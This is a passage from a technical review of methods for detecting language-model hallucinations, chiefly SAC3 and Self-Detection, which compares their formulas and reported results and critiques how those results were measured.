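- SAC3-Q = (1/(n_q·k)) Σⱼ Σᵢ d(P₀, (xⱼ, Tᵢ(xⱼ))). The target answers each of the k rewordings n_q times.
- SAC3-M = (1/n_m) Σᵢ d(P₀, (x₀, Vᵢ(x₀))). The verifier answers the original question n_m times.
- SAC3-QM = (1/(n_qm·k)) Σⱼ Σᵢ d(P₀, (xⱼ, Vᵢ(xⱼ))). The verifier answers each rewording n_qm times.
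- SAC3-all = SAC3-Q + λ(SAC3-M + SAC3-QM). The weight λ sets how much the verifier counts, and its default is 1.

The self-check used ten samples at a temperature of 1. For the other scores, each model answered each question once. The judge compares each new pair only with P₀, so SAC3 needs no clusters and avoids the order effects that can change a semantic entropy score. Like SelfCheckGPT, it scores each answer separately.

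Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scores with the number 3691, which is prime. The target says that it is not, because it is divisible by 7 and 13. New samples also say that it isn't prime, though one of them gives the divisors as 7 and 19, so SC2 is 0. The target then answers three rewordings:

- "Is the number 3691 prime?"
- "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?"
- "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?"

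The target model answers yes to all three rewordings, which contradicts its first answer each time, so SAC3-Q is 1. The verifier answers that 3691 is prime under the original wording and all three rewordings, so SAC3-M and SAC3-QM are also 1. With λ = 1, SAC3-all is 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, the highest possible value.

Most cases would be less clear-cut. If the target contradicted the original answer on seven of ten rewordings, and the verifier contradicted it on the original question and on eight of ten rewordings, the total would be 0.7 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.5. Setting λ to 0.5 would reduce the total to 1.6 and the maximum to 2.

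Intuit ran the 3691 example with its own code and got a different result. In four of five new samples, the model answered that the number was prime, so the self-check gave the false answer a score of 0.8. The false answer scored only 0.6 with five rewordings, because the judge counted two of the replies as agreeing with it. In one, the model claimed that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 527, and in the other it evaded the question by saying that it could not factorize numbers manually. The self-check did better than the rewordings in this run, so the published example is best read as an illustration of the method.

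### Results on yes-or-no questions

The two sets of yes-or-no questions that SAC3 uses come from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a study by a different team (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). One set asks whether each of 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. All of them are, so the right answer is always yes. The other set has 500 questions asking whether there was ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college. The team removed every combination that matched a real senator, so the right answer is always no.

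For the SAC3 tests, Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves, such as "No, it is not a prime number", instead of collecting the target's own answers to these questions. They justified this by noting that most of GPT-3.5's real answers were a plain yes or no. In one test, they used equal numbers of true and false answers and measured AUROC. In another, they used only false answers and measured how many scored above a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the verifier models in brackets.

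| Detector | Primes, AUROC | Senators, AUROC | Primes, false answers caught | Senators, false answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC2 | 0.659 | 0.561 | 48.2% | 29.6% |
| SAC3-Q | 0.994 | 0.997 | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| SAC3-QM (Falcon) | not given | not given | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| SAC3-QM (Guanaco) | not given | not given | 94.4% | 45.6% |
| SAC3-all (Falcon) | not given | not given | 97.8% | 84.6% |
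| SAC3-all (Guanaco) | not given | not given | 99.4% | 85.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call the figures in the last two columns accuracy, but on a set with no true answers they measure only recall. A detector that flagged every answer would score 100%. The paper's introduction also wrongly lists the AUROCs for the two sets as 99.4% and 97.0%. The second figure is the recall on senators, where the AUROC was 99.7%.

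The results on senators were much weaker with other target models. SAC3-Q caught 91.1% of the false answers about primes with GPT-4 and 90.3% with Google's PaLM 2, but only 61.6% and 66.3% of those about senators. The self-check caught just 18.4% and 19.2% of the false answers about senators. The paper describes this comparison as using balanced data, but its GPT-3.5 figures for the two sets are identical to those from the test with only false answers, so the figures in this comparison are probably recall too.

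### Knowledge or a change of default?

The fixed answers are a serious problem for the near-perfect AUROCs. If a program answered every rewording with "it is prime", whatever the number, SAC3-Q would give every false answer a score of 1 and every true answer a score of 0, for an AUROC of 1. The same program would get 0.5 on a test set with as many composite numbers as primes, again with half of the answers false. A test on primes alone can't distinguish a model that can identify primes from one that has switched its default answer.

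Zhang, Press and colleagues fixed the answers so that every mistake would come with a specific false claim they could check, such as a wrong factorization. This design suits a study of how models justify their mistakes, but not a test of whether a detector can separate true answers from false ones.

Models of that period tended to give one default answer when asked whether a number was prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, in response to a study that had used only primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

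The study they were responding to, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), now includes 500 composites as well as the same 500 primes. When asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-3.5 was right 50.5% of the time in March and 60.4% in June, where guessing gives 50%. The June version reached 76.2% when told to reason step by step. Many of the composites were easy, since the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5. It seems unlikely that rewording the question would let a model with these scores tell primes from composites almost perfectly.

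A bias towards one answer could explain the jump on primes. In surveys, acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models have it. All three rewordings in the 3691 example describe the number as prime in other words, so "yes" is the right answer each time, as it is for four of the five rewordings in Intuit's run. The model evaded the fifth, which asked whether 3691 had any other factors and so had "no" as its right answer.

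A model's preference for "yes" or "no" can depend on the form of the question, which SAC3 varies. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured this preference across 48 combinations of model and language. All 48 favored "no" when the question was plain, but the preference reversed in 19 of them when the question contained a negation.

The senator results are some evidence against the bias explanation. The right answer to every senator question is no, so a preference for "yes" would make the rewordings less useful, yet the AUROC rose to 0.997. That preference alone can't explain both results. Still, the model might have had a separate default answer for senator questions. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 first named Quentin Burdick as a North Dakota senator who had attended MIT. After two rewordings, it said that it lacked current information and knew of no such senator. A cautious reply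 like this is always right on a set with no real matches. Adding questions about senators who did attend the named college would test whether the rewordings helped the model recall facts or only made it more cautious.

There is evidence that models can sometimes answer these questions correctly but don't. Zhang, Press and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No", before doing any reasoning. When they added "Let's think step by step", ChatGPT's error rate fell from 67.8% to 0.4% on primes and from 30.6% to zero on senators. This supports the idea that a question's wording can keep a model from the right answer, although all the questions in each set still had the same right answer. AI as Normal Technology adds that the models often listed the divisors they should try and then gave a result without doing the divisions.

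The self-check's score on senators also seems low given these error rates. ChatGPT answered about a third of the senator questions wrongly at a temperature of 0.9, almost the same share as at zero. About two thirds of its samples should therefore contradict a false "yes", and the self-check should catch most of the false answers, but it caught only 29.6% of them. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, or the judge may have overlooked contradictions.

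### Refusals and the combined score

Falcon and Guanaco caught few of the false answers about senators. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusals, because both models often output that they lacked the information to answer. Under the published formula, however, refusals should raise recall. "I don't have enough information" doesn't mean the same as "Yes, there was such a senator", so the judge should return 1 and raise the false answer's score above the threshold. Recall fell instead, so the judge probably scored many refusals as agreement, as it did with the evasive reply about 3691. It would be better to remove refusals before computing the score, or to count them separately.

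The combined score, SAC3-all, has a different problem. It adds the verifier's scores, which cannot be negative, to SAC3-Q, so it can never be lower than SAC3-Q. At a threshold of 0.5, SAC3-all must therefore flag every answer that SAC3-Q flags. Yet SAC3-Q caught 97.0% of the false answers about senators, while SAC3-all caught 84.6% with Falcon and 85.6% with Guanaco.

The reported numbers require some step that the formula omits. Suppose SAC3-Q is 0.6 and the verifier's scores are both 0. The printed sum is 0.6, above the threshold, but the average of the three scores is 0.2, below it. Averaging would explain the drop, but neither the paper, including its appendix, nor Intuit's usage instructions describe any rescaling. The instructions stop before computing SAC3-all. Anyone who wants to use the combined score has to choose a new threshold on labelled answers. Averaging wouldn't change the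 AUROCs, because dividing every score by the same number keeps the answers in the same order.

### Results on open questions

The other two test sets avoid the fixed-answer problem. Zhang and colleagues took 250 questions from HotpotQA, had GPT-3.5 answer them, and compared the answers by hand with the reference answers. They built a second set of 250 examples from NQ-open in the same way. These are the AUROCs:

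| Detector | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SC2 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| SAC3-Q | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| SAC3-QM (Falcon) | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| SAC3-QM (Guanaco) | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| SAC3-all (Falcon) | 0.845 | 0.771 |
| SAC3-all (Guanaco) | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording alone raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on each set. The gain is far smaller than on the yes-or-no questions, but it is better evidence for the method because a default answer can't produce it as easily. The sets are small, and the paper gives no error bars. If half of the 250 answers are wrong, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. Both detectors scored the same answers, so the difference between their AUROCs is somewhat more reliable than either AUROC alone.

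GPT-4 and PaLM 2 showed similar gains from rewording. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.872 on HotpotQA and from 0.763 to 0.829 on NQ-open. PaLM 2's rose from 0.758 to 0.828 and from 0.679 to 0.727, respectively. But the hand-labelled answers came from GPT-3.5, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention labelling new ones for the other models. If GPT-4 was checking GPT-3.5's answers, even its "self-check" compared two models, with GPT-4 as the verifier.

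Rewording the question may not be the only reason SAC3-Q did better than the self-check. The self-check sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, while Intuit's example uses a temperature of zero to answer the rewordings. If the experiments also used zero, SAC3-Q also benefited from less random answers, which would reduce false alarms like the one in the first senator example. Answering the rewordings at a temperature of 1 would separate the two effects.

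The best result on HotpotQA, 0.880, came from the verifier's answers alone. Zhang and colleagues give this figure in their introduction as SAC3's result, but adding the target's answers to the reworded questions lowered it to 0.870. On NQ-open the same verifier did worse than the target, and the combined score only matched SAC3-Q. Of the four pairings of verifier and dataset, only Falcon on HotpotQA gave a combined score higher than both of its parts. Combining the scores mainly helps a user who doesn't know in advance which model will do better on their questions.

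The weight λ is meant to help with this choice. A higher weight on the verifier improved the combined score on HotpotQA, where the verifier was strong, and a lower one was better on NQ-open. Zhang and colleagues suggest a weight above 1 when the verifier specializes in the subject of the questions, and below 1 when it is a small general model. Guanaco doesn't fit this rule well, since it was a small general model and yet a higher weight on it improved the HotpotQA score. In practice a user would need some labelled answers to set λ, though the rest of the method requires none.

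Intuit later released FastSAC3, a version of the software that runs the model calls in parallel. Its AUROC was between 0.671 and 0.682, much lower than the 0.813 for SAC3-Q in the paper. Intuit tested it on 100 examples that it calls HotpotQA-halu, the paper's name for its HotpotQA set, but the examples may be different. In the copy of the instructions kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the name links to HaluEval, a separate hallucination benchmark. The lower scores suggest that the results depend heavily on the test set, but they don't refute the published scores.

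### The cost of rewording

With ten rewordings and one verifier, SAC3-all needs about 53 model calls to check one answer: one to write the rewordings, ten to filter them, ten for the target's answers, 11 for the verifier's and 21 to compare the pairs. A self-check with ten samples and the same kind of judge needs 20. The comparisons make up a large part of SAC3-all's calls, and Zhang and colleagues suggest putting them all in one prompt.

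Using only three rewordings also cuts the total to 18 calls. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rewordings from two to ten, the gains became small after about five, and they recommend two to four for practical use. FastSAC3 showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.682 for three samples and 0.680 for 15, while the time per question rose from 2.23 to 5.45 seconds. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which used SAC3-Q as a baseline with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also cites two to five rewordings as enough.

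Later methods keep SAC3's basic idea but change how much they compare. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi) compares several models' answers to reworded prompts in finer detail, to find the inaccurate parts of an answer. *Anchor and Check*, which describes SAC3 as the closest earlier work, uses the target model's greedy answer and at most two further checks.

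## Self-Detection, which measures disagreement across rewordings and how unusual the question is

Self-Detection also rewords the question, but it needs only the target model. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* at about the same time as SAC3. SAC3 checks one particular answer, whereas Self-Detection mainly estimates whether the question is beyond what the model knows. It combines the agreement among the answers to the reworded questions with a measure of how unusual the original question's wording is.

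The method assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge gives inconsistent answers when a question is reworded. It also assumes that a model answers worse when a question is unlike its training text, because it is more likely to misread the question.

Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT in two different wordings who wrote the lyrics of the patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja". It named Ravi Shankar Sharma the first time and Pyarelal Santoshi the second, but the reference answer is Vanshidhar Shukla. In SAC3's example with the number 3691, the rewordings led to the right answer. Self-Detection can catch the error even when every answer is wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from each other.

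### From rewordings to clusters

For open questions, the target model writes ten rewordings at a temperature of 1 and then filters out those that change the meaning, as in SAC3.

In multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, a small change of wording can change the right answer, so Zhao and colleagues reword these questions by fixed rules instead. They reorder the options of a multiple-choice question and replace the names of people in an arithmetic problem. One problem describes a restaurant with six reservations a night, each for two $5 meals and a $5 bottle of wine, and asks how much it makes from two nights a week. The right answer is $180, but ChatGPT answered $240 when the owner was named Tom and $108 when he was named Kanan.

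These rules preserve the meaning almost perfectly, but they are a weaker test than real rewording. Reordering the options mainly shows whether the model favors a position in the list, and changing a name leaves the rest of the problem the same. If the phrasing of an arithmetic problem misleads the model, it will probably do so in every version.

The target model answers each version of the question once with greedy decoding, so differences between answers come from the wording and not from random sampling. For multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, a program extracts the final answers and checks whether they match exactly. For open questions, the target model labels each pair of answers "Same" or "Contradicted". It has no third label for a refusal or an answer that is merely vaguer.

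The program then builds clusters much as semantic entropy does, but it starts from a random answer and compares each later answer with a random member of each cluster instead of the first. If the model's judgments conflict, two runs on the same answers can therefore produce different clusters.

### Consistency and entropy

Suppose there are n answers, including the answer r to the original question. I(rᵢ, r) is 1 if another answer rᵢ matches r and 0 if it doesn't. The first measure of agreement is

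Consistency = (1/(n − 1)) Σ I(rᵢ, r), summed over the other answers.

The second is the entropy of the clusters, which uses the same formula as the discrete version of semantic entropy.

Zhao and colleagues interpret higher entropy as more variation among the answers, but their printed formula omits the minus sign, so its values are zero or negative and fall as the answers vary more. The error should not affect their main results, because their classifier works equally well with either sign.

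For example, ten answers might fall into clusters of 5, 3 and 2, with the original answer in the cluster of 3. Two of the other nine answers agree with it, so the consistency is 2/9, or 0.22. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats. The table compares this case with three others.

| Cluster with the original answer | Other clusters | Consistency | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
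| 3 | 5 and 2 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 3 | seven of 1 each | 0.22 | 1.97 |

Unlike entropy, consistency depends on which answer the user received. The last two rows have the same consistency but different likely explanations. When seven answers agree on a single alternative, the model may well be able to answer correctly but have failed to do so under the original wording. Seven different alternatives suggest that it is guessing.

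### How unusual the question is

The other two features come from the question alone. A language model can assign probabilities to the tokens of a question as well as to those of an answer. The atypicality of a question q is its negative log-likelihood,

A(q) = −Σ ln P(x_t | earlier tokens), summed over the tokens x_t of the question.

Self-Detection uses both A(q) and the average per token, A(q)/N(q), where N(q) is the number of tokens. The two can rank questions differently. A question with ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a sum of 23.0 and an average of 2.30. A question with twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, has a higher sum, 32.2, but a lower average, 1.61.

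The idea of measuring how unusual a question is comes from *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023), which studied image and text classifiers. It found that models were less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs, meaning their stated probabilities exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin. Its language-model tests had Alpaca-7B classify film reviews, questions and news articles by choosing from a short list of labels, so it was unclear whether the result would hold for all forms of factual questions.

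Computing atypicality requires the question's token probabilities, so the full method is gray-box. Zhao and colleagues could not get these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they tested those two models with a black-box version that uses only consistency and entropy.

### A classifier trained on labelled questions

Zhao and colleagues combine the features with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They drew 500 questions from each dataset for training, 500 for choosing settings and 200 for testing. They also added the ten rewordings of each training question. The full method therefore needs questions with known answers, although they describe it as relying on no external resources.

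Training on labels seems to add little. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version without training, which rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 and combines them with equal weights. It scored lower than the trained version in all 12 tests on the open models Vicuna-13B and Llama2-13B, but only by 0.024 on average. Both versions beat every rival detector in the same ten tests. Anyone using the untrained version has to reverse the consistency score before adding it, because high consistency means low risk.

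### Results on four models

The table gives PR-AUC on six datasets. ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice sets on school science and everyday knowledge, GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and FaVIQ and ComQA contain factual questions. "Sampling" is a plain self-check that draws ten answers to the unchanged question at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model and detector | ARC | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | SVAMP | FaVIQ | ComQA |
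| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, guessing | 0.108 | 0.225 | 0.118 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 0.271 |
| ChatGPT, sampling | 0.142 | 0.260 | 0.527 | 0.305 | 0.571 | 0.318 |
| ChatGPT, Self-Detection without atypicality | 0.409 | 0.402 | 0.563 | 0.282 | 0.597 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4, guessing | 0.063 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.377 | 0.230 |
| GPT-4, sampling | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.513 | 0.373 |
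| GPT-4, Self-Detection without atypicality | 0.365 | 0.427 | 0.368 | 0.248 | 0.563 | 0.590 |
| Vicuna, guessing | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.359 | 0.549 | 0.316 | 0.353 |
| Vicuna, sampling | 0.427 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.244 | 0.508 |
| Vicuna, Self-Detection | 0.546 | 0.629 | 0.533 | 0.712 | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Llama 2, guessing | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.343 | 0.574 | 0.314 | 0.373 |
| Llama 2, sampling | 0.712 | 0.618 | 0.474 | 0.638 | 0.592 | 0.653 |
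| Llama 2, Self-Detection | 0.777 | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.703 | 0.398 | 0.524 |

Self-Detection had the best score in 20 of the 24 combinations. The other detectors were a version of SelfCheckGPT and, for the two open models, two scores based on the answer's token probabilities. The SelfCheckGPT version combined BERTScore with token probabilities, so it wasn't the prompt variant that did best in SelfCheckGPT's own tests.

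Of Self-Detection's four losses, the two on SVAMP are small and the other two, both with Llama 2, are large. It scored 0.398 on FaVIQ, compared with 0.592 for plain sampling, and 0.524 on ComQA, compared with 0.653. Zhao and colleagues don't explain these results.

The rewordings can't be the whole cause, because plain sampling scored lower when Zhao and colleagues added atypicality to it, falling from 0.592 to 0.402 on FaVIQ and from 0.653 to 0.541 on ComQA. An uninformative extra feature shouldn't lower the scores this much, so the combining step may be the problem, or the scores may not have been computed in the same way. The FaVIQ results are also odd because sampling did worse than guessing with Vicuna but far better than guessing with Llama 2, even though both models have the same reported error rate on this dataset, 67%.

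Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since each test set has only 200 questions and the results have no error bars. GPT-4's guessing level on ARC, 0.063, corresponds to about a dozen wrong answers.

For a detector of wrong answers, the guessing level should be close to the share of wrong answers. This holds for ChatGPT and GPT-4, but mostly not for the open models. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama 2 got 65% of GSM8K questions wrong, yet its guessing level there is 0.343, close to the share it got right. The same mismatch appears on most of the datasets for both open models, with ComQA the clear exception. *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* (Srivatsa and Kochmar, 2024) reports that Llama2-13B solved 37% of GSM8K problems, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues' error rate is right. Most of the PR-AUC scores for the open models therefore probably measure how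 well a detector finds right answers. These scores can still be used to compare detectors within one column, but they can't be compared with the scores for ChatGPT or GPT-4.

### What each part contributes

Removing atypicality lowered the score on the two open models by 0.061 on average, and removing consistency and entropy lowered it by 0.093. On ARC, however, atypicality mattered more than consistency and entropy for both models. On FaVIQ and ComQA, atypicality gave Llama 2 no benefit.

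A more useful test of this method replaces the answers to rewordings with ordinary samples and keeps atypicality. With Vicuna, rewordings did better than ordinary samples on all six datasets, by 0.034 on average. With Llama 2, the average difference was only 0.001, and ordinary samples did better on four of the six. The evidence that rewording improves on sampling is much weaker than it appears from the main table, at least for Llama 2.

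Using 20 or 30 rewordings instead of ten slightly improved results with ChatGPT on three datasets. SAC3 gained little from using more than about five. On open questions, Self-Detection cost about twice as much as sampling, or 9.2 cents per question with GPT-4 at the prices of the time. On multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, it cost about the same as sampling, because rewording by rule requires no model calls.

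### How accurate are the steps?

Zhao and colleagues checked samples of the output by hand. Of 100 rewordings, all of the multiple-choice ones kept their meaning, as did 99% of the arithmetic ones. The arithmetic errors came from confusing the names of people and animals. For open questions, 95% of rewordings kept their meaning with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 93% did with Vicuna and Llama 2.

They also compared 400 clusters with a person's grouping. The multiple-choice clusters scored 100% and the arithmetic ones 88% to 93%. On open questions, the clusters scored 89% for ChatGPT, 90% for GPT-4, 83% for Vicuna and 81% for Llama 2.

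Zhao and colleagues call this second measure precision, but it only measures whether matching answers stay together. For each group that the person made, the formula finds the output cluster that contains most of the group, then calculates the share of the group's answer pairs that are in that cluster. A program that put every answer into a single cluster would score 100%, so the measure detects answers that the model wrongly separated but not answers that it wrongly merged.

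### The questions ChatGPT got wrong

Zhao and colleagues also looked at what ChatGPT's "unknown" questions, the ones it answered wrongly, had in common. For open questions, they used the number of search results as a rough measure of how well known a subject is. Google returned about 7.5 million results for unknown questions and 10.9 million for known ones. Bing returned 1.3 million and 2.6 million.

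The difference is in the expected direction, but the counts are weak evidence. If they are averages, a few questions with very high counts could explain much of the gap. The number of results also depends on how a question is phrased, and pages that match its words may not contain the answer.

For the other two types of question, Zhao and colleagues give examples instead of counts. ChatGPT tended to fail when a problem needed several steps or mixed different operations, as in the restaurant problem. It also failed on questions with distracting details. One question was about a performer who steps onto a "launch platform" to begin a show. The intended answer was "trapeze", but the options included "cape canaveral florida" and "nasa".

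In another example, a girl starts with 38 cards of one kind, gives some of her cards away and is left with 376 of that kind, which is impossible. The answer is only the difference between two final counts, so the model should ignore the rest. Still, a wrong answer to such a question may partly reflect a fault in the dataset.

Examples of failures can't show that a feature causes them, since the questions ChatGPT answered correctly may have the same feature. Srivatsa and Kochmar compared successes with failures, using GSM8K and four open models. They trained simple classifiers on features of each problem and its worked solution to predict whether a model would always or never solve it. The best classifier for each model was right 72% to 81% of the time. The number and variety of arithmetic operations were among the most useful features, which supports the point about reasoning steps. The most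 useful feature was the number of noun phrases in the question, which tends to grow with the question's length.

### Does atypicality measure more than length?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unknown questions are more atypical than known ones, based on their summed negative log-likelihood. For Vicuna, this averaged 228.4 for unknown questions and 204.0 for known ones, and for Llama 2 it averaged 202.4 and 185.1.

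However, every extra token adds to the sum, so longer questions get higher values even if their wording is ordinary. With the same average per token, unknown questions would need to be only 12% longer than known ones to produce Vicuna's gap, and 9% longer to produce Llama 2's. Zhao and colleagues report neither the lengths nor the averages per token for the two groups.

Models fail more often on longer arithmetic problems. In *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that the GSM8K problems GPT-3.5 got wrong were longer than those it got right. They then had GPT-4 expand the stories from an average of 77 tokens to 386 without changing the calculation, and accuracy fell by an average of 15 points across four commercial models. *Read Before You Think* (2025) reports a similar decline for GPT-4 when GSM8K problems are sorted by length. The summed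 score would therefore predict some arithmetic errors even if it measured only length.

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict, before a model generates anything, whether its greedy answer will be right. Two of the baselines have other names but rank questions exactly as A(q) and A(q)/N(q) do, so the results allow a direct comparison of the two versions of atypicality. The table gives the range of AUROCs over three models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

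| Dataset | Summed | Per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.64–0.66 | 0.53–0.54 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.59 | 0.59–0.62 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.51–0.53 | 0.58–0.60 |
| MuSiQue (several facts per question) | 0.54–0.66 | 0.54–0.55 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.49–0.54 | 0.50–0.52 |

On GSM8K, dividing the sum by length removes most of the signal, as expected if the sum mostly measured length. On SciQ the per-token version does better, so the wording carries some information apart from length. On SimpleQA neither version is much better than guessing. Atypicality also gives a much weaker signal than the answers do. For the largest model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached 0.72.

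The trained classifier in Self-Detection can also use length directly, because it receives both A(q) and A(q)/N(q), whose ratio is the number of tokens. Part of the 0.061 that atypicality adds may therefore come from length. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by giving the classifier the token count alone.

### Other tests of unfamiliar questions

Researchers can check directly whether a question resembles the training text when that text is public. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) used the RedPajama models, which have a public training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They measured the question's log-likelihood per token and counted how often short sequences from the question occur in the corpus. These measures predicted errors on open questions with an AUROC of about 0.6 at best, and had no measurable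 relation to errors when the model answered from a supplied passage.

One reason may be that unusual wording is a poor sign of missing knowledge. In NQ-Open, 21% of four-token sequences in the questions never occur in the corpus, and many of these are ordinary phrases. A model constantly receives sequences that are new to it and often answers correctly anyway.

The value of atypicality also varies greatly between tasks. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a threshold on the question's perplexity, which ranks questions in the same order as per-token atypicality. For Llama2-7B, the threshold predicted whether responses were good with 92% accuracy on turning data into text, but only 50% on translation. Their labels mix factual errors with unfaithfulness and general quality, so these figures are only a rough guide to factual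 questions. A classifier trained on hidden states was more accurate overall, and its accuracy varied much less between tasks.

A classifier trained on features of the question can also learn facts about the dataset instead of facts about the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make this objection to hallucination predictors in general. If a model does badly on history, a predictor can score well by flagging every history question, even if it can't tell which ones the model can answer. It can also learn that questions with two options are easier to guess. Such shortcuts stop working when the mix of questions changes.

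Seo and colleagues don't test Self-Detection, but the objection applies to its atypicality features. The same questions will probably be atypical for different models trained on similar text. One could compute atypicality with a different model and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the features mostly describe the question rather than the target model's knowledge.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

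Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect persistent errors. The method may also miss other errors because the model writes the rewordings itself and may not vary the question enough. They plan to use real users' questions for more variety.

Atypicality could still raise the risk score when all the answers agree, but it may not do so for popular misconceptions, which often concern familiar subjects and which people ask about in ordinary words. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception, Chen and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.54 for the per-token version and 0.56 to 0.60 for the sum. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding verifier models or external knowledge for these errors.

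## Errors that survive rewording, and what a second model adds

Rewording a question exposes an error only if the model's answer changes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often answers change, using 16 open models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

In one example, Llama 3 8B Instruct was asked who, in the US civil rights movement, was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and it consistently chose Rosa Parks. The right answer is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier. The Parks story is much more common online, which probably explains the error.

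### How often the answer changes

Ganesh and colleagues put each question to a model under several prompts that should all lead to the same answer. On Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they used 20 orders of the answer options. On TruthfulQA, they used 50 orders of the six sample questions and answers that come before the real question. On Wiki-FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten automatic paraphrases.

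They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions. Let Gᵢ(x) be the model's choice on question x under prompt i. There are two measures:

- Ambiguity is the share of questions for which Gᵢ(x) ≠ Gⱼ(x) for at least one pair of prompts i and j.
- SC(x) is the probability that Gᵢ(x) = Gⱼ(x) when i and j are two prompts picked at random. Ganesh and colleagues call this self-consistency, but it measures agreement across prompts, not across samples from one prompt.

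A question counts as ambiguous if even one of the 20 prompts changes the model's answer, although SC is still 0.90 in that case. An answer counts as consistent if SC is at least 0.8, which allows at most two of the 20 answers to differ. The researchers call a consistent wrong answer a "prompt-agnostic error". They count all inconsistent answers as "randomness", including those that are right under the default prompt.

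On Med-HALT, accuracy hardly depended on the prompt. Its standard deviation across prompts was below 1.5 percentage points for every model and below one for most. Yet ten of the 16 models changed their answers to more than half of the questions depending on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, ambiguity (the share of questions whose answer changed with the prompt) was only 14% to 23%, even with 50 prompts.

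Subtracting ambiguity and average accuracy from 100% gives a lower bound on the share of questions that get the same wrong answer under every prompt. If a model's answer to a question never changes, the answer is either always right or always wrong, and the share of questions it always gets right cannot exceed its average accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong answer under every prompt |
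| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | at least 45% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | at least 44% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | at least 5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | at least 34% |

On TruthfulQA, at least about 70% of both models' wrong answers were completely stable. On Med-HALT, the two models were equally accurate but failed in different ways. The number of errors a consistency check can find therefore depends on the model as well as the subject, and accuracy alone doesn't predict it.

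The TruthfulQA prompts did not reword the questions, so some of these errors might not survive real rewording. On Med-HALT, as in Self-Detection, reordering the options may only reveal a preference for a position in the list. Of the three, only Wiki-FACTOR has paraphrases. Its ambiguity was 37% to 48%, but nobody checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Multiple-choice items also limit the model to a few given wrong answers, whereas users mostly ask open questions.

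### Do detectors track truth or consistency?

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency and not correctness. They tested four scores:

- Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen answer is per token.
- Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.
- Surprisal compares the final hidden state for the question alone with the one for the question plus the answer.
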